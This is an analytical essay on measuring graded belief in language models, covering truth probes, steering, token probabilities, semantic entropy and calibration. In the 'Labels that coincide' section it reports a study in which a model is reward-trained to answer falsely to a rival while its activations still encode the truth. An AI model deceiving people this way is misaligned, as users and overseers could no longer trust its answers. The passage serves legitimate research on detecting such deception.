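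If half the people who label a vague statement such as "Sixty is old" call it true, a good probe should give it about 0.5, even though the model may not be in doubt about anyone's age. Other statements are neither true nor false, or at least have no obvious label. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* uses invented examples such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" to train the third output of its probes, "neither". This keeps nonsense out of the middle of the true-false scale. But interpreting "neither" as suspended belief is questionable, because the probe learns that category from made-up names, whereas a person can suspend belief about whether a real coin will land heads and still understand the statement.

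### Labels that coincide

A probe that sorts true statements from false ones may be detecting another property that coincided with truth in its training set. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead, using a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model is supposed to report the bit correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so labels from those trials alone can't determine which of the two a probe measures.

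Jayabahu used rewards to train a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model until it answered falsely in every rival trial he tested. A probe that he had fitted only on ally trials ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, with an average AUC of 0.006 at the final layer. The truth could still be recovered from the same activations, since a probe fitted on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000. But this second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may just have been reading a copy of the secret bit, which is in the prompt. Jayabahu therefore claims only that the truth is recoverable, not that the model believes or uses it.

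Some probes might follow a mixture of the true bit and the prescribed answer. Suppose each contributes +3 or −3 to the total. With an ally the two agree, so the total is 6 or −6 and the score is above 0.99 or below 0.01. With a rival they disagree, so the total is 0 and the score is 0.5 on every trial. The model would be lying without hesitation, and the probe's score of 0.5 would come from the choice of examples used to train it.

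The model's preference among answers may be another such property. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained correctness probes on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, with the correct answer always labeled positive. In some training sets the model gave the correct answer more probability, and in others it gave the wrong answer more. On new questions, probes trained on the first kind of set picked out correct answers better than a baseline that ranked answers by their average log-probability, and probes trained on the second kind did worse than the baseline. Yu and colleagues also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, with the more probable one labeled positive. These probes beat the baseline on two sets of questions, although their training data contained no correct answers.

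If a probe follows the answer a model favours even when that answer is wrong, it is an unreliable detector of truth, but it comes closer to measuring the model's opinion than a perfect truth detector would. However, the probe follows the probability that the model will give a certain answer to a certain question, and that probability need not be a credence.

### A method that penalizes 0.5

An older method dispenses with labels of truth altogether. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They took a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and wrote it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They recorded the activations for both versions and subtracted the average for all the "Yes"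 versions from one and the average for all the "No" versions from the other, so that the probe would not simply detect the final word. The probe then gives the two versions scores p⁺ and p⁻, and the loss is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the scores add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term requires one of the two scores to be low. The method's final score for "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

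| p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Final score for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.71 | 0.5 |

These figures follow from the formula, and they show that a final score of 0.5 is ambiguous. It could come from two coherent scores of 0.5, or from a contradictory pair in which the probe rates both "Yes" and "No" as almost certainly true. If the two versions produce the same activations, the probe has to give them the same score, and the loss is lowest when that score is 0.4. The loss is therefore lower for two scores that add up to 0.8 than for the coherent answer of 0.5 and 0.5.

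The penalty also makes scores near 0 and 1 hard to interpret. If a model is undecided about a statement, moving the scores for the statement and its negation from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.25 to 0.01, and moving them to 0.1 and 0.9 lowers it just as much. With the usual loss for a labelled probe, extreme scores are penalized when the evidence is mixed. If half of a group of statements the probe can't tell apart are true, raising their score from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average loss from 0.69 to 1.20. A labelled probe can therefore learn to give middling scores in such cases, but contrast-consistent search discourages them for every statement.

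Burns and colleagues wanted their method to answer questions correctly, and it did so fairly well. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over ten sets of questions and five of their six models, compared with 67.2% for a strong method based on the models' outputs. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the output-based accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. It is less clear whether such a probe finds knowledge in particular. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but the next most prominent difference may also have nothing to do with knowledge.

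### Conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that a representation inside a language model should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree, but that degree reflects how belief-like the representation is, not how confident the model is.

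To count as accurate, the probe's readings should be mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. If the representation is meant to be a credence, Herrmann and Levinstein want it to do well under a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected result when they report their actual credences. But the test questions have to concern settled facts, where the best possible probe gives only 1s and 0s, so a simple on-off marker of truth would also pass. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding statements like "There are an even number of stars in the Milky Way", on which no model could reasonably have a firm opinion. A score of 0.5 there would be encouraging, but a probe trained on a balanced set would give the same score if the activations contained no relevant information.

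Coherence looks more promising because it includes the laws of probability, but passing this test would not establish much about credence either. The scores for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, for instance, and "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" should not score higher than either half. Some early probes fell well short of this. Herrmann and Levinstein found that one method's accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences. A probe that scored every truth 1 and every falsehood 0 would obey all the laws of probability, so only coherence among intermediate scores would be evidence of degrees of belief. Even that evidence would be inconclusive, because a careful researcher's own probabilities would be coherent too.

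Herrmann and Levinstein also require the score to stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. One of their reasons is that we could then understand the model as representing the world in roughly one way. The divided model doesn't represent Spanish grammar in one way, so a probe that gave the rule 0.95 in one framing and 0.05 in the other would fail the condition but might be measuring the model's state correctly. Incoherent scores can come from a faulty probe or from the model itself, and we can't distinguish these cases using the condition alone.

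Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the activations work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein mention some weak evidence against it from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Without uniformity, scores can't be safely compared across subjects, because a score of 0.5 for a rule of grammar may not mean the same thing as a score of 0.5 for the location of a city. Uniformity is not evidence of a graded credence, however, since an on-off marker could also be uniform.

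The last condition, use, requires that the model, when it produces its output, draw on the representation as one would draw on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. A researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood, and the model now recommends a newspaper. This would be evidence of use, but an on-off marker could produce the same change. If the representation is a credence, a smaller push should have a smaller effect. For example, the model might still recommend the umbrella but put a lower price on it.

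### Probability relations among scores

The probes in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability* allow a direct test of coherence. The paper probes 12 models on plain statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, and on conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". It adopts a theory on which a conditional of this form is true only if P is true and x is not false, so the conditional's score for "true" should never be higher than P's. (An ordinary conditional probability can be higher than the probability of P, because it excludes the cases in which x is false.) The theory implies three more such constraints.

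At most 0.21% of the pairs for any combination of model and subject met all four constraints exactly, but the violations were mostly small. The typical adjustment needed to make the scores coherent was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. If a probe gave both a statement and its negation 0.95, each score would need an adjustment of 0.45.

This gives some support to the credence reading, though less than the small distances suggest. The training labels for the conditional statements came from the same theory of conditionals, so a probe that learned its labels well would be roughly coherent whether or not the model had credences. The paper describes its scores as estimates of epistemic support, not as direct observations of a unique set of credences inside the model.

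The same paper also finds that claims with similar probe scores can differ in stability. It defines the stability of a claim P as the share of other statements x, among those the probe does not classify as false, for which the score of "Given x, P" stays above a threshold. The researchers matched pairs of claims with nearly equal scores but different stability, then had a simulated user challenge the model three times about each claim. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's answers moved more, on average, for the less stable claims, though most of these differences were not clearly distinguishable from zero. If the pattern is real, a single probe score does not fully capture how the model will respond to pressure, much as a single credence does not capture resilience.

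Another approach uses a task with a correct degree of belief at every step. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), models choose among three flights and receive feedback over several turns, and a program called BayesAssist provides the standard for how beliefs should change. The researchers tried to predict the change in BayesAssist's belief from the difference between a model's activations at two successive rounds of feedback. After fine-tuning, they could read this change and two other quantities from the models' middle layers onward. The labels are graded, which is an advantage over true-or-false labels. But the researchers note that the probes can't show whether the belief plays any causal part in the model's predictions.

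### Changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses a direction in its activations, a researcher can steer the model and check whether its behaviour changes. Steering means adding a multiple of that direction while the model is running. This always changes the probe score, as a matter of arithmetic. For the probe with two weights of 3, adding 1/6 to each activation raises the total by 1, and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.73.

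Steering a model along a direction related to truth often changes how many of its answers are truthful. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered selected parts of a model called Alpaca toward truthful answers, and the share of its answers that were truthful rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. A stronger push also made the model less helpful, since a reply such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Cho and colleagues changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in a model called Qwen2-7B. Both results suggest that directions related to truth affect what models say. They don't show that a push makes a model somewhat more confident in a given statement, because the overall rate could also change if some answers flipped completely.

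The clearest evidence of a graded effect comes from steering a model's confidence in its own answers, which is different from steering along a truth probe's direction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They selected two groups of questions that the model had answered correctly, one with a large gap between its confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, and one with a small gap. They used the average difference in activations between the groups as the steering direction. On 500 other questions, the model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence, and the rate changed almost linearly in between.

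This is how a credence should work if the model answers whenever its confidence is high enough. The model would switch from abstaining to answering at a different point for each question, so its overall abstention rate would change smoothly. However, the direction comes partly from the model's tendency to abstain, so its effect on abstention is unsurprising. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67.1% of the effect went through a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers. But their measure of this shift includes the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstained whenever that option was the most probable. A stronger test would use the same direction to change a quite different choice, such as how much the model would stake on its answer.

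Researchers have also steered models' reports of their confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence rose and fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports a similar test with a direction for the quality of medical evidence, using random directions for comparison, but draws no causal conclusion. A change in reports is weaker evidence than a change in choices, since steering might affect only the words a model uses for confidence.

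*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that large pushes can also trigger a particular answer token. A push might make the model choose the letter A whatever A stands for. If the researcher alternates the meanings of the letters, the effect cancels out and looks like no effect. Yu and colleagues applied a fixed push, designed to favour correct answers, to a small Gemma model. It favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. The push seems to have strengthened the model's existing preference rather than raised its credence in the truth.

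None of these experiments changes a truth probe's score for one proposition in small steps and records what the model would pay for a bet on it. For the Spanish rule, a researcher could start with a score of 0.5 and a model that trades the $1 ticket at 50 cents, then gradually raise the score. The price need not match the score exactly, since the score depends partly on the training set. But if the score reflects a credence, the price should rise steadily whether the model is stating the rule or using the nouns, and a push of the same size in a random direction should have little effect. If the price stayed at 50 cents and then jumped to 95, that would suggest the probe's direction works more like a switch.

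## What token probabilities and repeated answers measure

If a language model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 when someone asks whether a claim is true, 0.7 is the probability of a word, not necessarily the model's confidence in the claim. Whoever runs the model can change that probability without changing the model. Unlike probe scores, output probabilities don't depend on a researcher's labels, but that alone doesn't make them a more direct measure of confidence.

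### Logits and temperature

Researchers call the scores that a model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary logits. Before the software applies the softmax formula, it divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature. The probability of token i is then

exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Suppose a model assigns logits of 2 to "Yes", 1 to "No" and 0 to "Perhaps" after a yes-or-no question, and that we can ignore all other tokens.

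| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | "Perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

The logits are the same in every row. Halving the temperature squares the odds of "Yes" against "No", so they rise from 2.7:1 at a temperature of 1 to 7.4:1 at 0.5. At temperatures near 0, the model almost always gives its most probable token, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely.

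The user can also restrict which tokens the software may draw. In top-p sampling, the software keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" and "No" have a combined probability of 0.910, so with a threshold of 0.9 the software drops "Perhaps" and the chance of "Yes" rises to 0.731. With a threshold of 0.5, only "Yes" remains.

### Keeling and Street's three measures

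*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes three common ways of measuring a model's credence. Suppose the claim is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and take a reply of "75%" to mean a credence of 0.75. She can also ask who directed the film 100 times and count the answers. If 95 of them are "David Fincher", the model's credence in the claim is supposedly about 0.95, and if Fincher gets 40, Sofia Coppola 35 and Quentin Tarantino 25, it is supposedly about 0.4. Or she can state the claim, add "True or False?" and take the probability the model assigns to "True" as its credence.

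Keeling and Street think researchers who use these methods mean "credence" literally, as a state that helps explain what a model does. They consider it plausible, but not established, that models have such states. Even if models do have them, the methods might not detect them.

One problem with reported confidence is that the software draws the figure at random, so the model could have given a different one. Repeated reports can still be useful, as repeated readings from a slightly erratic bathroom scale are. Keeling and Street allow that a hundred reports mostly between 93% and 97% might indicate a credence of about 0.95. But relying on many reports is a form of counting repeated answers, which has its own problems.

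If a model has a credence, it is presumably encoded in the model's weights. But how often the model repeats an answer depends partly on the user's settings, and in the example above the share of "Yes" could be 51%, 67% or 87%. Keeling and Street reply in part that the settings need not be arbitrary. They suggest a temperature of 1, the value developers typically use in training, and top-p sampling with a threshold of 1, which excludes no token. Over many trials, the answers then occur with the probabilities the model learned.

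This seems like a good reply to the worry about distortion. Someone who knows the temperature can even correct for it when the answers are single tokens. But the reply doesn't explain why the probabilities at a temperature of 1 should be credences. Keeling and Street say we lack an account of how a model's credences would reliably show up in the distribution of its answers.

### From words to propositions

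Reading a token's probability directly avoids random sampling, but it gives the probability of a piece of text rather than a credence in a proposition. Keeling and Street look for a bridge principle, a rule for getting from the first to the second. The credence can't just be the probability of "Yes", because the model might also answer "sure" or "absolutely". Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative tokens is better, but irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" also get some probability, so the affirmative and negative totals don't add up to 1. The obvious fix is to divide the affirmative total by the sum of the two totals.

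Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a formula of this kind. They put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model. Let as(p) be the total probability of all the responses that assent, from "Yes" to "I couldn't agree more", and let ds(p) be the total for those that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

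With the logits above and a temperature of 1, this is 0.665/0.910, or about 0.73. The formula applies to any proposition and requires no change to the model. It also allows for irrationality, since the credences it gives p and not-p need not add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues think a rational believer's credences should add up to 1, but that a believer can fail to meet this standard. They limit the account to revealed belief, the belief shown in the model's answers, because it would misstate the beliefs of a model that lies.

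Keeling and Street reject the normalized principle because it leaves out words like "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure". Unlike "triangle", these words express an attitude to the claim, so excluding them seems arbitrary. Hofweber and colleagues exclude them so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credence, which would be difficult if the hedges were already part of the credence. But this can give strange results. Suppose a model gives "Probably not" a probability of 0.96, "Yes" 0.03 and "No" 0.01. Normalizing over "Yes" and "No" gives a credence of 0.75, even though the model's answer would nearly always be "Probably not". Including the hedges is also difficult because, as Keeling and Street point out, there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

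The formula also relies on one wording of the question. Keeling and Street note that models can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and a bridge principle would have to specify which of them counts. The wording matters a great deal for the divided model. Asking it "Is it the case that all Spanish nouns ending in -a are feminine?" is asking for the rule, so the formula gives 0.95. The 0.05 never appears, because nobody has asked for a translation. Hofweber and colleagues could say that 0.95 is what the model reveals when asked directly, but this figure would be a poor guide to which article the model puts before *anarquista*.

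### The chance of saying yes

Even if a claim can be worded only one way and the speaker never hedges, her chance of affirming it may not equal her credence in it. Suppose two people both have a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow, and must answer yes or no each time someone asks. One says yes every time because she always gives the answer she thinks is more likely, while the other says yes 70% of the time. Hofweber and colleagues' formula would assign them credences of 1 and 0.7. It would also assign a credence of 1 to someone whose actual credence was 0.51 if she always gave the more likely answer.

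The chance that a model says yes depends on both its credence and its policy for answering. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as changing the policy. If the odds of a yes are 7 to 3 at a temperature of 1, they are about 12.7 to 1 at a temperature of one third, which raises the share of yes answers from 70% to 93%. At temperatures near 0, the model says yes almost every time.

Training also affects the policy. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and its loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in that text. If "yes" is the next word in 70% of relevant passages, the model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7. This favours the second speaker's policy, although the model is matching what people write, which may not be true.

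Tests with right and wrong answers favour the first speaker's policy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats a point by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. With a credence of 0.7, always saying yes scores an average of 0.7 points per question. Saying yes 70% of the time averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and abstaining scores zero. Training that rewarded a model this way would push it to put all its probability on the likelier answer, even if that answer were only slightly likelier.

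### Sorting answers by framing

Suppose for now that the two invented models answer like the second speaker, so the chance that a response fits the rule about Spanish nouns equals the model's figure for that framing. If a researcher collects 100 responses from each model in each framing, she should expect about 100 of each model's 200 responses to fit the rule. The uncertain model would produce about 50 of these in each framing, and the divided model about 95 in one and 5 in the other.

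The law of total variance separates these two patterns. If q is the chance of a 1 in a given framing, and the framings are equally common, then

total variance = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

E is the average over framings. The first term is the random variation within framings, and the second is the variation between them. For the divided model, q(1 − q) is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in both framings. Its two values of q are each 0.45 from their average of 0.5, so Var(q) is 0.45² = 0.2025.

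| | Average q | Within framings | Between framings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Divided model | 0.5 | 0.0475 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |

If the researcher pools the responses without recording the framing, she can estimate only the average and the total variance, and more responses won't help her tell the models apart. Once she sorts the responses by framing, she finds that 81% of the divided model's variance lies between framings.

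But she needs enough responses per framing. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) divides the variance in responses among the task, the wording and repeated draws from one prompt, and it warns against treating noisy averages as exact. With one response per framing, the uncertain model would answer the two framings differently half the time, and the estimate of Var(q) would average 0.125, although the true value is 0. With 100 responses per framing, the estimate would average about 0.001.

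A looser test could miss the difference. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a "semantic illusion" as a case where a model answers the original question incorrectly but answers at least one equivalent wording correctly. If the uncertain model got the original wrong, it would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one of ten other wordings right by luck.

The variance also depends on the policy for answering. If both invented models always gave the likelier answer, the divided model would still stand out, with a variance of 0.25, all of it between framings. But a model at 0.51 in both framings would have no variance and would look like a firm believer. A model at 0.51 in one framing and 0.49 in the other would look completely divided, although it is hardly different from the uncertain model.

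*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures random variation by repeating one wording with ten random seeds, and measures the effect of wording by testing 30 variants at a temperature of 0. A temperature of 0 keeps random variation out of the second measurement, but it could also let a tiny shift in probability reverse the answer to a yes-or-no question.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) apply the same law to whether answers are correct. They altered questions from standard tests with typos, padding, extra context and paraphrases that were supposed to leave the right answer unchanged. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's results. That figure is an upper limit on their effect, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and could not separate out random variation.

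Some of these alterations are also poor examples of framing, since a typo may just make a question harder to read. On multiple-choice tests, the worst change to individual words lowered accuracy by an average of 9.3% for GPT-5 and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. The worst paraphrase lowered it by an average of 5.7% and 0.4%, respectively. Sensitivity to wording therefore varies a lot between models. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether a model was unsure of its answer to each version or confidently gave different answers.

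### Grouping answers by meaning

Answers to open questions are harder to count than yes-or-no answers because a model can express the same answer in many ways. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that this can also affect which answer the model gives. In one example, the probability of the right concept was spread over several forms, including "Saint" and "St", so the model gave a wrong answer whose probability was mostly on one token. In nine Qwen and Llama models, the correct concept had a total probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers.

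Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with synonyms by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The probability P(c) of a group c is the sum of the probabilities of its members, or simply its share of the sampled answers if the token probabilities aren't available. The semantic entropy is then

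SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c).

Three equally likely ways of saying "Paris" have an entropy of log 3 (about 1.10) if they are counted as different answers, but a semantic entropy of 0 because they share a meaning. Two equally likely answers with different meanings have a semantic entropy of log 2 (about 0.69).

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Grouping answers by meaning isn't always clear-cut. When asked for the launch date of a television service, a model sometimes gave 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The method counted these as different answers and so classified the model as uncertain.

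If someone always gives the answer she thinks likelier, her semantic entropy is 0 whether her credence is 0.51 or 0.99, so grouping her answers does not reveal her credence. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is not suited to consistent errors, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same criticism. Cho and colleagues obtained an AUC of only 0.58 with semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, which they attribute to models confidently repeating common misconceptions.

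Temperature also affects semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) found more errors with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, and concluded that confident errors are not specific to a temperature of 1. But lowering the temperature generally makes repeated answers more alike, whatever the model's credence.

Semantic entropy also fails to detect a divided model, because Farquhar and colleagues vary only the random seed, not the question. The uncertain model's entropy is 0.69 in both framings. The divided model's is 0.20 in both, the same as for a model at 0.95 throughout, so even someone who measured the entropy in each framing could think the divided model had a settled opinion. To detect the division, she would also have to check which answer is more common in each framing, or subtract the average entropy within framings from the entropy of all the answers together. The difference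 is 0.49 for the divided model and 0 for the other two. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to rephrased questions, which would be a step in this direction.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further to follow instructions and to give responses that people or automatic scorers rate highly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this post-training. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had no post-training, were generally well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. For example, when 70% of the answers fell in the largest group, that group's answer was right about 70%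 of the time.

Many post-trained models were overconfident. The type of training seems to matter. Among three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base version and one further trained only to imitate example responses were better calibrated than one also trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred of two responses.

Nakkiran and colleagues' partly conjectural explanation supplies some of the mechanism that Keeling and Street were looking for. Suppose that, across many questions, a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right for only 60% of the questions. The model could lower its pretraining loss by giving those answers less often, so pretraining should remove the mismatch. This works only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. Training to maximize a reward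 need not remove the mismatch. Even when the mechanism works, it connects only how often the model gives an answer to how often such answers are correct, and a useful forecast of accuracy may still not be a credence.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) draws a similar contrast between imitating examples, which leads a model to match frequencies, and reinforcement learning, which leads it to maximize reward. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token in a response fell steadily during reinforcement learning. Growing confidence about facts cannot fully explain this, because one of the prompts asks for a short description of two children playing with a ball on the beach, which could reasonably begin with many different words.

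In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) examined the probabilities that models give to the letters A to D in multiple-choice tests. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. A researcher can correct scores that are too high if they are still higher for the questions the model is more likely to get right, but not if every score is close to 1.

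Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Among models that reason in writing before they answer, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and kept a wider spread, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early and became polarized. Müller and colleagues did not control how any of these models were trained, so they can't tell which part of the training caused these differences.

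Müller and colleagues also tried versions of Keeling and Street's three measures on longer answers. Instruction-tuned models mostly reported a few high confidence figures, which did not correlate with accuracy. When judging their own answers, many models gave "True" a probability close to 1 whether or not the answers were right. Only the agreement among ten repeated answers was well calibrated. Müller and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that this is because repeated answers come from separate attempts. A model might conclude yes in seven attempts and no in three, and assign 99% probability to its final word each time. Only the seven-to-three split would then show its uncertainty.

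This is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that repeated answers from post-trained models were poorly calibrated even when the models reasoned step by step. Among other differences in method, Müller and colleagues had models judge each multiple-choice option separately, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues used open questions. Nakkiran and colleagues also found a case where agreement understated accuracy. When base models reasoned through grade-school math problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up much less than 100% of their answers.

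Post-training may also create a framing effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of the miscalibration of instruction-tuned models to how they assess their own answers. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, such models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. This is not purely a framing effect, because the source of an answer can be evidence about whether it is right. But a measure that uses only one of the two formats would miss the difference.

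This is awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, who argue that base models generally have no beliefs. On their view, the function of a base model's internal states is to predict text, and a false representation that does this well is not defective. Training for truthfulness can give those states a new function and so turn them into beliefs. But post-training also tends to push token probabilities toward 0 and 1. If a post-trained model with a credence of 0.7 gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99, as it might, the formula will misstate the strength of its belief. A base model might give "Yes" a well-calibrated 0.7, but on their view it would probably have no belief to measure.

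## Whether calibration presupposes a settled belief

Calibration is a relation between a set of numbers and a set of outcomes, and the numbers can come from anywhere. So a base model's 0.7 can be well calibrated even if the model believes nothing. This may sound contradictory because, in people, good calibration usually goes with knowing how much one knows.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

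A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p she uses, a share p of the claims she gives that probability are true. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) applies this definition to a model's answers. The model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives a probability p of being correct, a share p are correct.

Forecasters seldom use exactly the same number often enough to check this directly, so researchers sort forecasts into bins of similar values. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between forecast and frequency, weighted by the size of each bin:

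ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|.

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total number of forecasts, acc(b) is the share of claims in the bin that are true, and conf(b) is the average forecast in the bin. An invented set of 100 forecasts illustrates the calculation.

| Forecasts in bin | Average forecast | Share true | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
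| 40 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.08, but different bins could change it. Suppose the middle bin consists of 20 forecasts of 0.5, of which 14 are true, and 20 forecasts of 0.7, of which 10 are true. Each group is off by 0.2, but the errors cancel and the bin contributes nothing to the ECE. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE would be 0.16.

A forecaster can also have a low ECE without being informative. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated. Foster and Hart therefore prefer to judge forecasters by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. It is the sum of two parts:

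Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

The calibration score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days with that forecast. The refinement score is the average variance in the weather among days with the same forecast, so it is low when the forecaster has separated rainy days from dry ones. Both forecasters have a calibration score of 0, but their refinement scores are 0 and 0.25.

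### Calibrated devices and outside predictors

Suppose a roadside thermometer displays the chance of ice. Its maker checked how often ice formed at each temperature in past winters and printed the percentages beside the scale. If the thermometer points to 60% on a hundred mornings and ice forms on sixty of them, that figure is calibrated, but nobody would say that the thermometer is 60% confident of ice. The maker may once have had that credence, but the scale would stay calibrated even if he forgot it.

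The thermometer works only while the climate is stable, but a forecaster can be calibrated even when the climate is changing. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that some procedures produce forecasts that are sure to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather. As *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out, these procedures use randomization and require no knowledge of the process that generates the outcomes. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has expertise, and even weaker evidence that it has beliefs.

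An outside predictor can also be calibrated about a language model's answers. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on records of which answers eight models had got right and wrong, then had it estimate whether other answers were correct. On answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was not among the eight, the small model's expected calibration error was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for Qwen3-32B's own token probabilities. Whether or not the small model has credences, its estimates are not Qwen3-32B's credences.

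Numbers like these are useful no matter who or what produces them. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that calibration is equivalent to a guarantee about decisions. Suppose a town council always takes the action that would be best if the displayed chance of ice were correct. If the display is calibrated, the council could not have done better in the long run by consistently responding differently to any particular figure. This holds for any bounded costs of salting the road and of accidents, and the council does not need to know how the display works.

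### Numbers, answering policies and confidence

When researchers call a language model well calibrated, they may mean only that some numbers associated with the model, such as token probabilities, probe scores or another model's estimates, match the observed frequencies.

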